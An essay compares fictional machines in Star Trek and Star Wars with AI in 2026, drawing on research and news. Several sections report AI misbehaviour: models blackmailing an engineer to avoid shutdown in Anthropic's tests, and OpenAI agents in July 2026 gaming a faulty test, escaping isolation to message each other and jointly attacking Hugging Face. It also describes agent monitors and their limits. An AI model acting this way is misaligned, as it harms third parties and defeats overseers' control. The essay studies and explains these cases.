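In November 2026, Disney's research group presented three small talking robots named Vilo Vele, Kado Bre'a and Jibu Bre'a. In the story they are Anzellans, the tiny living species to which C-3PO's mechanic Babu Frik belongs, rather than droids. TechSpot's *Disney's new Star Wars robots use AI to react to guests* (2026) explains how they work. Hidden cameras and microphones record what visitors do and say and send it to Amazon's cloud servers. A fast AI model handles split-second reactions, such as looking at somebody who has just walked up, while larger,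 slower models plan longer exchanges. Disney divided the work this way because the illusion fails if a guest waves and the robot responds a second late.

The models choose what each robot says and does and when, but they never generate new lines or movements. Disney's designers, called Imagineers, wrote all the dialogue, which the robots play from recordings, and designed every gesture. As Krol (2026) writes in *‘Our most advanced Audio-Animatronics in the world’*, "AI isn't writing the script." Earlier Disney figures either repeated a fixed show or had a hidden operator. The recent robot of Olaf, the snowman from *Frozen*, also has a hidden operator, who steers it with a portable games console. The Anzellans need no operator during the conversation because the models choose from lines and gestures prepared in advance.

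This form of control is strict and easy to understand. A robot may confuse a child by picking the wrong line, but it can't insult her with one that nobody at Disney approved. The method works because a theme-park character has very little to do. A machine that could only choose from a list would be useless as a doctor or a programmer, because it would meet problems the list didn't cover.

The robots may also give visitors the false idea that they have met machines with minds. In one scene that Disney describes, all three turn to a guest at once. One speaks in a mixture of English and Anzellan, another blinks and tilts its head, and the third looks at her before saying that they have something special for her. People wrote the robots' words, but a guest could naturally feel that all three had noticed her. Disney planned to show the robots first at an Amazon conference in Las Vegas later that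 month and had not committed to putting them in a park.

### *Terminator* talk in an Oakland court

On 28 April 2026, the first day of his testimony against OpenAI, Elon Musk said he wanted "a Gene Roddenberry outcome". Musk had co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and given it about 38 million dollars. He accused its leaders of betraying its purpose as a nonprofit by turning it into a business, and used references to films and television to explain why he thought that purpose mattered. He told the jury that AI "could kill us all", and the Washington Examiner's *Musk warns against 'Terminator outcome' in OpenAI testimony* (2026) reports him saying that the day it surpasses human intelligence "is approaching fast".

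According to Roytburg, Musk testified that OpenAI originated in an argument with Larry Page, a co-founder of Google. Musk said that Page predicted in 2015 that AI would bring utopia, and that when Musk worried about the risks, Page called him a "specieist", meaning someone who favours humans over the digital life-forms of the future. This is Musk's account, and Page might describe the conversation differently.

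Star Trek doesn't clearly take Musk's side in that argument. Picard, who defended Data's freedom, might have sympathised with part of Page's complaint. Musk also described the aim of Neuralink, his brain-implant company, as "AI-human symbiosis", but the best-known union of people and machines in Star Trek is the villainous Borg. A speaker who uses a title this way can tell a jury which future they like, but leaves out what people would have to build, forbid or share to get there.

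Two days later, Musk was still talking about the Terminator. The Decoder's *Elon Musk calls himself a fool for giving OpenAI $38 million* quotes another of his remarks: "If we build the robots, I can make sure that they're safe". Musk was using the film to argue for letting his own companies build the machines. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later gave the court nearly the opposite reason for founding OpenAI, saying that advanced AI should not be under the control of any one person, "no matter how good their intents are". Altman's worry is closer to Star Wars, where the danger usually comes from whoever commands the droids.

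"We're not going to talk about extinction in this case," Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers ruled on 30 April, as quoted in the A.V. Club's *OpenAI trial judge tells Elon Musk to knock it off*. SFist's *In OpenAI Trial, Elon Musk Really Wants Jury to Know* (2026) reports that she told Musk, referring to the jury, "They got it. It's enough." Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, protested that the risks were real and that many experts believed in them, including Stuart Russell, a Berkeley AI researcher who was due to testify. "I believe you may believe that," the judge replied, according to NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios*. She found it ironic that Musk had a company in the same field despite these risks, and suspected that plenty of people would not want to put humanity's future in his hands, but she said that this didn't matter either.

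In the fuller exchange, she gave no opinion on whether AI might kill everyone, so her remark was not an official finding that AI risk is science fiction. TechRadar nevertheless wrote that she "shut down claims AI could pose a real-world threat". The case was about a nonprofit's promises, and a jury could decide whether OpenAI had broken them without knowing how dangerous AI is.

The verdict didn't address the question either, and the futures imagined in Star Trek and the Terminator films had no visible effect on the result. On 18 May, after two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. Their role was advisory, but the judge adopted their finding and dismissed his claims, as AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports.

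The stories' influence on Musk himself is also uncertain. His testimony shows that he uses them to explain his fears and that he expected jurors to recognise them at once, but he might have been just as afraid if he had never seen *The Terminator*.

Not everyone who warns about AI welcomes such help. Emilia Javorsky directs the Futures program at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI and other dangers. She complains in Scientific American that when the institute began issuing warnings, the press illustrated all its coverage of them with a Terminator. Real AI systems, she says, "have no malevolence, no human intent to them whatsoever". She can reject the robot villain and still think the technology dangerous, so a person who dismisses a warning about AI as science fiction still has to answer the argument behind it.

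### Stories written to order

The Future of Life Institute responded to the Terminator by paying for different stories. Its Worldbuilding Competition asks teams from several disciplines to imagine futures with friendly AI. Scientific American describes four of the results: a central AI that shares out goods fairly, digital nations without borders, artificial governance programs that argue for peace, and an AI that helps people build a more inclusive society.

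The institute also joined Hollywood, Health & Society and other organisations to create the Blue Sky Scriptwriting Contest, which rewards television scripts about fair uses of AI. The winning script in the first contest, in 2022, is set in a town where AI serves every resident equally, until the first murder in a generation unsettles the town. In another entry, AI advisers draw on Indigenous wisdom to help a society live sustainably. In a third, AI has moved heavy industry off the planet and the land is recovering.

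Javorsky justifies these projects by arguing that people can't steer towards a good future if nobody has imagined one. The "imagination gap" that Vicsek and Pinter found among students in Budapest gives her argument some support. Studios already make plenty of stories about killer robots, but Kate Langrall Folb, who directs Hollywood, Health & Society, sees "very few depictions of a greener, safer, more just future". A prize could make it worth a writer's time to attempt a subject that studios neglect.

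An obvious objection is that the prize is advocacy. The sponsors decide in advance that the AI in the scripts will turn out to be beneficial, so a winning script isn't evidence that real AI will. Viewers may also be less skeptical of a television drama than of a campaign leaflet, and if a studio films one of these scripts, most of its audience will probably never learn who offered the prize. Robin Hanson's complaint about persuasive fiction applies too, because a skilled writer could make a bad policy look just as attractive.

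Commercial fiction also selects its endings, though it does so to sell tickets, and the institute is at least open about its aims. These points answer the charge of unfairness better than the worry about accuracy. A hopeful story can mislead people as much as a gloomy one that invents problems, because it can hide real ones. For example, a story could show a central AI sharing out all the goods but leave out that the citizens can't overrule it, and such a world would not count as coexistence.

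The institute's plan for scenario maps addresses this worry better than the contests do. The maps would show where different decisions could lead over the long run, and the institute wants to give them to artists to turn into stories. A script based on such a map might have to show how people reached the good future, which Christopher Noessel found missing from films with friendly robots. However, the winning script includes a murder in a town that AI has made pleasant, which suggests that writers still need something to go badly wrong to create a plot.

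Nobody appears to have measured whether these projects change viewers' expectations. Expectations might also matter because they affect how chatbots respond. Scientific American describes research at the M.I.T. Media Lab in which people who expected a chatbot to be manipulative set off a hostile exchange, with the chatbot responding as they expected. A story would influence such an exchange through what the user believes and types, but the language model may also have been trained on the story itself.

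### When the audience is a language model

Developers first train a language model to predict the next fragment of text in an enormous collection of documents (*pretraining*), then train it to act as an assistant (*post-training*). The pretraining documents include a great deal of writing about AI, such as novels, film summaries, news reports and researchers' warnings. If most of the AI systems in those documents deceive people, a model told that it is an AI assistant might predict that it should deceive people too, and do so. Researchers call this *self-fulfilling misalignment*.

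Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in *Alignment Pretraining* by training four models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned), which is small by current standards. The first trained on ordinary web text. For the second, the researchers filtered out most discussion of AI and negative mentions of characters such as HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which removed about 9% of the documents. The third and fourth trained on ordinary text plus about 1% of invented documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI behaved badly in the third model's invented documents and well in the fourth's. These documents imitated research papers, news articles, lectures, science fiction and film summaries.

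The researchers then gave the models 4,174 questions, each offering a choice between an aligned action and a misaligned one. In one question, the model is designing its successor. It can give the successor the goals that its developers specified, or secretly make it loyal to the model's own values. The invented documents covered the same scenarios as the questions drawn from articles, but the researchers wrote none for the questions drawn from textbooks. The figures show how often each model chose the misaligned action:

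| What the model read | Article questions, before post-training | Textbook questions, before post-training | Article questions, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Ordinary text without most discussion of AI | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Ordinary text plus badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Ordinary text plus well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% | 9% |

For the last column, the researchers also instructed the models to be helpful, honest and harmless.

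Good examples had by far the largest effect. The improvement carried over to the textbook questions, so the model probably hadn't just memorised the right answer to each scenario. Adding good examples also worked much better than removing bad ones. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model trained on nothing about AI in dangerous situations has not learned how to act in one, whereas their hopeful documents often show an AI considering the harmful option and explaining why it declines.

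The evidence that hostile text does harm is less consistent. Random guessing would produce the misaligned action half the time, so 45% and 51% could partly reflect confusion. When the researchers used the hostile documents only in an extra 1% of training at the end, the rate on the article questions rose to 73.5%, which guessing can't explain. But after post-training, the model trained on hostile documents throughout pretraining had a lower rate than the model trained on ordinary text, 21% against 34%. Tice and colleagues think early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to remove. The versions trained on the hostile documents late didn't benefit in this way and stayed at 42% or 43%.

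Tice and colleagues acknowledge that choosing between two written options is very different from making a decision while using real tools. They had the resources for only one run of each model, so they can't say how much the figures would vary by chance. Models trained on the extra documents about well-behaved AI also scored slightly lower on seven tests of general ability, by an average of 2 to 4 percentage points.

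Invented documents can apparently shift models' values on other subjects too. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) uses them to change a model's values about animals, and cites earlier research in which such documents strongly affected what models believed and how they behaved.

### Anthropic's explanation for blackmail

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has made the most prominent claim about science fiction. In 2025 it published tests in which AI models from several companies sometimes blackmailed people to avoid being shut down. In one invented scenario, a model working for an organisation learns from emails that a man named Kyle is about to wipe it and that he is having an affair. Some models threatened to expose him, at a rate of up to 96% according to Dataconomy.

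On 8 May 2026 Anthropic said it believed the original source of this behaviour was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) write in *Teaching Claude Why* that the model "most likely" learned its expectations of AI from science fiction. News coverage was less cautious, with headlines such as *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”*.

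Kutasov and colleagues considered whether post-training had accidentally rewarded the behaviour, whether the behaviour had spread from other parts of the training, or whether post-training had left a gap. They favour the last explanation, because nearly all of Claude 4's safety training took place in conversations, while the blackmail test has the model acting on its own with tools. They argue that in an unfamiliar situation the model treats the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continues it as such stories usually go. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved considerably worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. This fits their account, because safety training may not carry over when the model is playing a different character.

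They then tried to change how the model predicted AI characters would behave. They had a language model write clearly fictional stories in which an AI follows Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document about how Claude should behave. The stories weren't about blackmail or the other tests. Training on 14 million tokens (words or parts of words) of these stories significantly reduced misaligned behaviour. A larger set of stories combined with documents about the constitution cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

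The larger drop can't be credited to fiction alone, because the model was also trained on the other documents. A comparison that more nearly isolates the effect of the stories comes from Kutasov and colleagues adding about 12,000 of them to the documents they were already using. Rates of blackmail and other misconduct fell further, by a factor of 1.3 to 3. Many of these stories were about ordinary difficult conversations. They described the AI's thoughts as it set boundaries or stayed calm, because the researchers wanted to teach good conduct and the reasons for it.

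Other training data also worked, and some of it may have been more efficient than fiction. Three million tokens of an assistant giving thoughtful advice to users facing ethical dilemmas did as much good as about 85 million tokens of scenarios that closely resembled the tests. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter public version, also points out that training on such scenarios can reduce blackmail in the test without improving behaviour on a broader assessment, so a model could score well and still misbehave elsewhere.

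### What remains in dispute

None of this proves that science fiction taught Claude to blackmail people. Kutasov and colleagues didn't compare Claude with a version trained without science fiction. They showed that good stories help, which is weaker evidence about the cause, because a remedy can work without reversing the cause of a problem. Tice and colleagues did remove fiction, but they also removed journalism and research, so their results don't isolate fiction's effect. Many of their questions came from the writing of people who worry about AI, so those warnings may be as much a source of bad examples as the films are.

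The explanation is also convenient for Anthropic, since it shifts some of the blame from the company's training to other people's novels. This recalls Jenny Kitzinger's charge that scientists use science fiction as an alibi. However, Kutasov and colleagues admit that their safety training had a gap, and a company that chooses to train on internet text is responsible for what its models learn from it.

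The two groups also disagree about whether stories work at all. Tice and colleagues tried old novels rewritten to include a kindly AI, such as a *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal artificial companion, and 28,872 new stories about a virtuous being with an invented name. Both kinds of fiction did much worse than the group's documents about high-stakes situations. The new stories helped somewhat when the researchers told the model that it was the being they described, which suggests that a model may learn how a character behaves without applying the lesson to itself.

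Several differences might explain the conflict. Anthropic used far more capable models and tested them in longer scenarios. Its stories narrated the AI's reasoning, whereas the AI in Tice and colleagues' stories was often a minor character, and most of the text was plot and scenery. The documents that worked for Tice and colleagues also gave reasons. Explaining a choice may matter more than whether the text is fiction, but nobody has compared the same stories with and without the explanations in both settings. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't know whether their stories needed so much psychological detail, or whether any stories about a kind and ethical AI would have worked.

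Neither experiment tested Star Trek or Star Wars, and there is reason to doubt that their kind machines would make ideal training material. Tice and colleagues count an AI as misaligned when it protects itself from shutdown or deceives the people in charge of it. By that standard, Data's refusal to be taken apart and R2-D2's trick with the restraining bolt would probably both count as failures. Audiences forgive them because the writers have made their good intentions clear, but engineers testing a real model can't take good intentions for granted.

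## How the fictional machines compare with the AI of 2026

A comparison of Data and R2-D2 with the real machines of 2026 is fairer if the writer chooses the features first and reports the differences as well as the similarities. Otherwise, it is easy to make either franchise look prophetic. Star Trek alone has many hundreds of episodes, and anyone who searches them for something like a modern product will probably find it.

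The table compares eight features. A feature matches if a franchise's usual pattern, rather than one unusual episode, resembles the AI systems in use in 2026. Choosing the features first doesn't fully remove hindsight, since anyone writing such a list in 2026 already knows about chatbots.

| Feature | Star Trek | Star Wars | AI in 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken interface | The crew talk to the ship, and it answers in plain speech | People talk to droids, though some only beep back | Assistants listen and talk, but much work still happens in typed text | Both match |
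| Order in which abilities arrive | Movement and logic first, easy conversation and emotion last | Movement and feelings early, speech only in some models | Fluent language came well before robots with R2-D2's practical skills | Both mostly miss |
| Initiative | The ship's computer waits for orders | Droids often make plans of their own | Chatbots wait, while agents carry on through long tasks | Star Trek matches chatbots, and Star Wars is closer to agents |
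| Number of copies | One Data, but many holograms with the Doctor's program | Millions of droids, but nobody copies the best ones | One company runs tens of thousands of agents at once | Both miss for their main characters |
| Part in building successors | People design almost every machine | Droids assemble other droids to their owners' designs | AI writes most of the code at one leading developer and leads some of the research | Both miss |
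| How control fails | One machine misreads its purpose, and the crew stop it | Somebody else gets hold of the controls | Hundreds of agents joined an attack that nobody had ordered | Star Trek matches the cause but not the ending, and Star Wars misses |
| Ownership | Starfleet owns the ship's computer | Individuals own droids | Companies own most leading models and sell access to them | Star Trek matches, and Star Wars matches in part |
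| Legal status | Tribunals grant narrow rights to Data and the Doctor | Droids have no rights | AI systems are not legal persons in the United States | Star Wars matches, and Star Trek can't yet be judged |

Some rows matter far more than others, so adding up the results would mean little. The spoken interface matters least, because Google and Amazon modelled their voice assistants on the *Enterprise*'s computer. Star Trek therefore deserves more credit for inspiring the product than for predicting it.

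### Talking before walking

Data can bend a steel bar, remember every Sherlock Holmes story and fly a starship alone, but jokes puzzle him. The writers assumed that a machine would find movement and calculation easy and struggle longest with humour and feeling. In Star Wars, nearly every droid moves around confidently, and R2-D2 can repair a ship under fire although he can't speak any human language.

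In reality, language models could write a passable joke or a letter of condolence before anyone could buy a robot with R2-D2's range of practical skills. Roboticists have known since the 1980s that tasks a small child does without thinking, such as walking across a cluttered room and picking up a cup, can be harder for a machine than tasks adults find difficult. They call this *Moravec's paradox*, after the roboticist Hans Moravec. Developers of language models also had an enormous amount of text to train on, while roboticists have no comparable record of physical sensations, such as how it feels to tighten a bolt.

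Star Trek's depiction of machines as logical was partly right. Computers could calculate better than people decades before they could hold a conversation. But the first popular chatbots wrote smoothly and still made mistakes in sums that a pocket calculator would get right.

Emotion is harder to compare because nobody knows how to tell whether chatbots feel anything. The comparison can only cover what they display. Chatbots easily produce warm, sympathetic language, while Data's stiff speech constantly reminds viewers that he is a machine. A viewer who has learned to expect such a sign won't get one from a chatbot.

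### Machines that carry on

A chatbot answers and then waits, much as the ship's computer does, but an agent keeps working. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, typically worked for about 45 seconds without human intervention. But the longest 0.1% of stretches lasted more than 45 minutes by January 2026, up from less than 25 minutes in October 2025.

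These figures suggest that most of the time, people still treated the agent like the *Enterprise*'s computer, with short exchanges and frequent orders, while a few gave it a job and left it alone. As the article's title indicates, agents were rare outside software development at the time, so most people's experience of AI resembled Star Trek more than programmers' experience did.

R2-D2 is a better fictional comparison for an agent on a long task. Princess Leia gives him one mission, and he works out the steps himself, including how to trick Luke into removing his restraining bolt.

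### One android and 30,000 agents

Data is one android in a crew of about a thousand people. Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time in August 2026, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions* reports that agents directed by employees worked about six hours for every human hour across the company that month, and 19 hours for every human hour in research.

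Agents are numerous because a developer can train a model once and then run many copies of it, each on a different task. The closest parallels are the Doctor's holograms in *Voyager* for Star Trek and the battle droids under a single control ship for Star Wars. But the machines audiences know best in both franchises are individuals.

This difference changes how people can supervise the machines. Data's crewmates trust him because they have worked beside him for years. Nobody can get to know 30,000 agents that way, so Anthropic relies on an automatic monitoring system that screens every action before an agent carries it out. In August the system examined more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000 in total.

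Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes a second system that reviews the agents' work afterwards. Each week it flags roughly 100,000 transcripts for further automated review, and people see about 50 of the most serious cases, or about one in 2,000. That may be a sensible use of their time, but safety then depends heavily on the software that decides which cases they see.

To judge how well the monitoring works, an outsider would need to know how many harmful actions got through and how many of the blocked actions were harmless, not just how many were blocked. This problem rarely comes up in either franchise because the characters can usually watch the machine.

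### Help with building the next machine

Both franchises are most clearly wrong about who builds the machines. In the stories, people design nearly all of them. Even Data, an android who builds a daughter, doesn't try to make her more capable than himself and then let her design the next android.

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development. "Leads" means AL4 on a scale from Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks the technology. As Mint explains the scale, AI at AL4 completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At AL3, it does large portions of a task under close direction. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI finds a problem, solves it and puts the solution into use without human involvement.

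The share of work at AL4 had risen very quickly, from less than 1% in February. By August, more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, but none was at AL5. Anthropic produced these figures itself from Slack messages and other internal records, and it calls the index a prototype. Someone else reading the same messages might draw the line between helping and leading differently.

Rai reports in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026, according to documents for the company's planned sale of shares. Engineers now spend more of their time directing and reviewing this work. Anthropic told investors that each version of Claude helps to build the next, which "compounds these gains". The company has an obvious reason to emphasise this before selling shares, but it also warns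 in the same filing that using AI to develop AI could be a considerable safety risk.

The amount of code produced is also a poor measure of progress, because engineers can produce a lot of it without making a better model. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, carried out a more useful check after Anthropic invited METR's researchers to study internal data and interview staff. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the 11-week investigation found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the cause.

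Staff with access to the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. That estimate and the much lower benchmark figure of 1.9 could both be right, because people may overestimate how much a tool helps them, and an engineer who writes code 12 times as fast may still have to wait for an experiment to finish. The staff estimates also came from informal polls and interviews, so the benchmark figure is the better guide to how fast the models were improving.

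Outsiders can't fully check METR's conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the researchers had found most informative, and that much of this evidence was open to several interpretations. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the cuts make the work harder to verify. He defended them in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. He also pointed to METR's conclusion that AI can't yet independently make the most important contributions to training a model.

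The machines of 2026 don't build their successors unaided, but they contribute much more than any machine on the *Enterprise* or Tatooine. Peace in the stories depends partly on machines changing little, so that old restraining bolts still work on new droids. Anthropic completed training runs for three unreleased models between July and October 2026. A control that worked on the first might not work on the third, so someone has to retest it on each model, with less time to do so if progress keeps speeding up.

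Anthropic acknowledged in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that AI able to build its own successors without people could increase the risk of humans losing control. How people secure, monitor and shape such systems would then matter much more. Neither franchise shows much of this, since its heroes seldom face a machine that other machines designed.

### An attack that nobody ordered

In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents to test how well they could break into software. Each was meant to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to leave messages for one another and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then took part in a several-day attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers.

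These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Two of the three investigators work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. They spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning.

Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of an unintended fault in the test, so they began looking for another way to get a passing score. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort, and the investigators think its main purpose was to learn how the scoring worked. Some agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned task but joined it anyway.

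Star Trek's writers understood this kind of failure quite well. The computer that creates Moriarty and the threat-analysis system Control both follow an instruction in a way that its author never wanted. OpenAI's agents failed in a slightly different way, because they tried to get the reward for a task without completing it, whereas La Forge's computer delivered exactly what he had asked for. None of the three failures required anyone to give the machine a wish to do harm.

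The stories are much less accurate about how such a failure unfolds. The M-5 acts alone, and Captain Kirk can address it by name. In July, agents divided up the work, handed each other assignments and sometimes risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. One agent sent roughly a tenth of all assignments during its active periods. Some agents with the same task formed teams with their own duplicates.

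The resemblance between OpenAI's agents and the Borg is fairly weak. The agents were separate programs that exchanged notes, while the Borg share one mind, and the investigators found them pursuing test scores, not conquest. They were dangerous because of how much they could do together to reach that rather petty goal.

The ending also differed from those on screen, where a captain might talk the machines into stopping or a single control ship might explode. Activity wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, and Wijk and colleagues don't know why so many ended then.

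In Star Wars, control usually fails because another person takes over the machine, as the Rebels do when they reprogram K-2SO. People can misuse real AI systems this way too, so the miss in the table applies only to the July attack. Still, a society that guarded only against human misuse would have been unprepared for that attack.

Wijk and colleagues had to leave much of the investigation's analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, because the transcripts were so long. The data also omitted a small part of the activity. They admit that some of their decisions about drafting and redaction were influenced by not wanting to discourage other companies from inviting investigators in, but they stand by their conclusions. The scale of the incident seems well established, but claims about what the agents in the incident were trying to do rest on what those agents wrote, which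 may not fully explain their behaviour.

### Who owns the machine?

Luke Skywalker can repair C-3PO, remove his restraining bolt or give him away. Someone who pays for a chatbot has far less power over it, because the company usually runs the model on its own computers and can alter or withdraw it. The customer's position is closer to that of the *Enterprise* crew, who use a computer that belongs to Starfleet. People can download some models and run them on their own machines, which is more like owning a droid.

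The difference affects who can misuse the machines. Control of droids in Star Wars is spread among millions of farmers, smugglers and senators, except when someone builds a droid army. A company that runs one model for millions of customers can correct or introduce a fault for all of them at once.

The droids that Owen Lars buys in Star Wars are clearly property, but the legal status of today's AI is less clear. *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, points out that American law hasn't settled whether an AI system is a product, a service, a platform or something else. The answer could affect who pays when an agent does damage.

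### Laws against artificial persons

American law doesn't recognise AI systems as persons with rights and duties of their own, and several states have passed laws to prevent this. Idaho passed the first in 2022, before ChatGPT appeared. AI was almost an afterthought in that law, which also denied legal personhood to animals, inanimate objects and parts of the environment. North Dakota followed in 2023 and Utah in 2024.

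Tennessee's bill excludes AI from the legal definitions of "human being", "life" and "natural person". It passed the state senate by 26 votes to 6 and the house by 93 to 2 (AI Law Wiki, *News State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026*, 2026). AI Law Wiki's *News Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026* (2026) reports that the governor then signed it. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) listed the bill as pending in June, but in September AI Frontiers counted Tennessee among the four states with such laws.

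By AI Frontiers' count, legislators in 12 states have introduced bills of this kind since 2022. Oklahoma's House passed one 94 to 2 in March 2026. Newer bills often go beyond legal status and declare that AI has no inner life. Missouri's *HB 1769* would treat AI systems as non-sentient for all purposes under state law and bar anyone from marrying one.

The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, as introduced, would also declare AI systems nonsentient. It defines AI as any software, machine or system that can simulate humanlike cognitive functions, including learning or problem solving. Data and the ship's computer would both fall under this definition, so the bill would have supported Riker's case at the hearing.

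AI Frontiers argues that the main effect of the four existing laws is to stop judges from recognising AI personhood. Phillipa Louvois stopped short of recognising Data as a person when she ruled that he wasn't property and left the question of his nature open. A judge in a state with one of these laws might still be able to protect a machine from being dismantled on other grounds, but not by treating it as a legal person.

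Supporters have practical as well as religious reasons for such laws. In Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*, lawmakers and legal experts worry that companies could escape responsibility by blaming an AI that counted as a person. A powerful AI might also use the right to own property to gain wealth and influence in ways that harm everyone else, although AI Frontiers adds that a sufficiently powerful one might do this without legal status.

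By copying an AI, a company could create thousands of artificial citizens and, if each had a vote, win an election with them. At Data's hearing, Picard used the prospect of thousands of androids as an argument for protecting him. A large population of beings that might suffer would need protection from cruelty, but giving them votes could still be dangerous if one company controlled how many there were.

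AI Frontiers nevertheless considers the bans premature. It cites the researchers Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, who argue that letting advanced AI systems own property and make contracts could help the law hold them accountable. An agent with its own goals, and money or computing power to pursue them, would have something to lose by breaking the law. Corporations already respond to fines without being conscious, but they do so because the people who run them fear losing money or going to prison. AI Frontiers accepts that nobody yet knows whether legal incentives would work on an AI system.

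The declarations about consciousness are harder to defend, because a legislature can't establish by vote whether a machine feels anything. The Regulatory Review notes that Anthropic describes its model's moral status as "deeply uncertain". A state could cite practical grounds for denying AI systems property and voting rights without declaring whether they are conscious.

For now, the law is closer to Star Wars, where nobody expects a court to hear a droid's case. Star Trek's rulings take place centuries from now and involve an android with no real counterpart, so current law can't show whether they were accurate predictions. Other countries may not follow the four states, and a later legislature could repeal the state laws, although AI Frontiers warns that such laws can be hard to undo.

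### No takeover so far

AI systems had not taken over by autumn 2026. This counts only against predictions that a takeover would already have happened. It gives no reason to prefer the coexistence that Star Trek and Star Wars mostly depict over a later takeover, because someone who expects lasting coexistence and someone who expects a takeover in 2045 would both have expected 2026 to pass without one.

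The long-run depictions also concern machines that don't yet exist. Anthropic's agents still work under human supervision, and METR found that people remained in control of the research. A peaceful year with such systems is weak evidence of what would happen with machines that can work unsupervised.

In the stories, peace depends partly on artificial persons being rare and droids never improving much. Neither condition describes AI in 2026, so these reasons for expecting peace don't apply. But coexistence might last for other reasons. Anthropic's monitor, which screens an agent's actions before they happen, has no close equivalent on the *Enterprise* or on Tatooine. If systems of this kind become good enough, people could live safely among millions of copied, fast-improving machines, keeping the peace both franchises depict by different means.

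### When the authors made real forecasts

Scriptwriters choose machines to suit a plot, so it may be unfair to judge their episodes as predictions. But some science fiction authors have also made explicit forecasts in essays and interviews, which researchers can check.

*Scoring the Big 3’s predictive performance* (Leech, 2022) compares predictions from the nonfiction of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, the three most famous science fiction writers of the mid-twentieth century, with what has happened since. Leech, who collected and scored the predictions with Misha Yagudin at the research firm Arb Research, concluded that the writers "weren't great, but weren't terrible either".

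*The track record of futurists seems fine*, an essay by the person who commissioned the study, explains why these three authors were chosen. They had made predictions about things somewhat like advances in AI, rather than matters such as population growth, and had probably thought about them with care. They were also famous for reasons other than the accuracy of their predictions. Picking people who were famous for being right would have made the result much too flattering.

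Some of the predictions are impressive. In 1964 Asimov wrote that people would use telephone screens to see the person they were calling, study documents and photographs, and read passages from books. That would still have been a good prediction in 2004. According to Big Issue, Clarke suggested on the BBC the same year as Asimov that brain surgeons in Edinburgh might one day operate on patients far away.

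Scoring such predictions takes a lot of judgement. Heinlein, for example, mentioned space travel while discussing retirement on the Moon. A scorer has to decide whether he meant travel for the masses, and whether a passing remark counts as a separate prediction. Two fair-minded scorers could give the same author noticeably different marks. Earlier assessors of futurists had the same difficulty and mostly concluded that the futurists' record is hard to judge.

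A score also means little without an estimate of how hard the predictions were. Being right half the time is excellent if a sensible guess would have been right one time in ten, but poor if it would have been right nine times in ten. The sample is also small, with only three men, all writing in English in the same period. The study gives some reason to think that careful people can say useful things about technology decades ahead, but it doesn't show how far anyone should trust a particular forecast about AI.

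The result applies even less to Star Trek and Star Wars, because Leech scored what authors said in their own voices, not their stories. A writer's stories and own statements can differ a great deal. Asimov denied having any gift of prophecy, and he liked to mention his short story "Everest", in which nobody would ever climb the mountain. It was published seven months after Edmund Hillary and Tenzing Norgay reached the summit.
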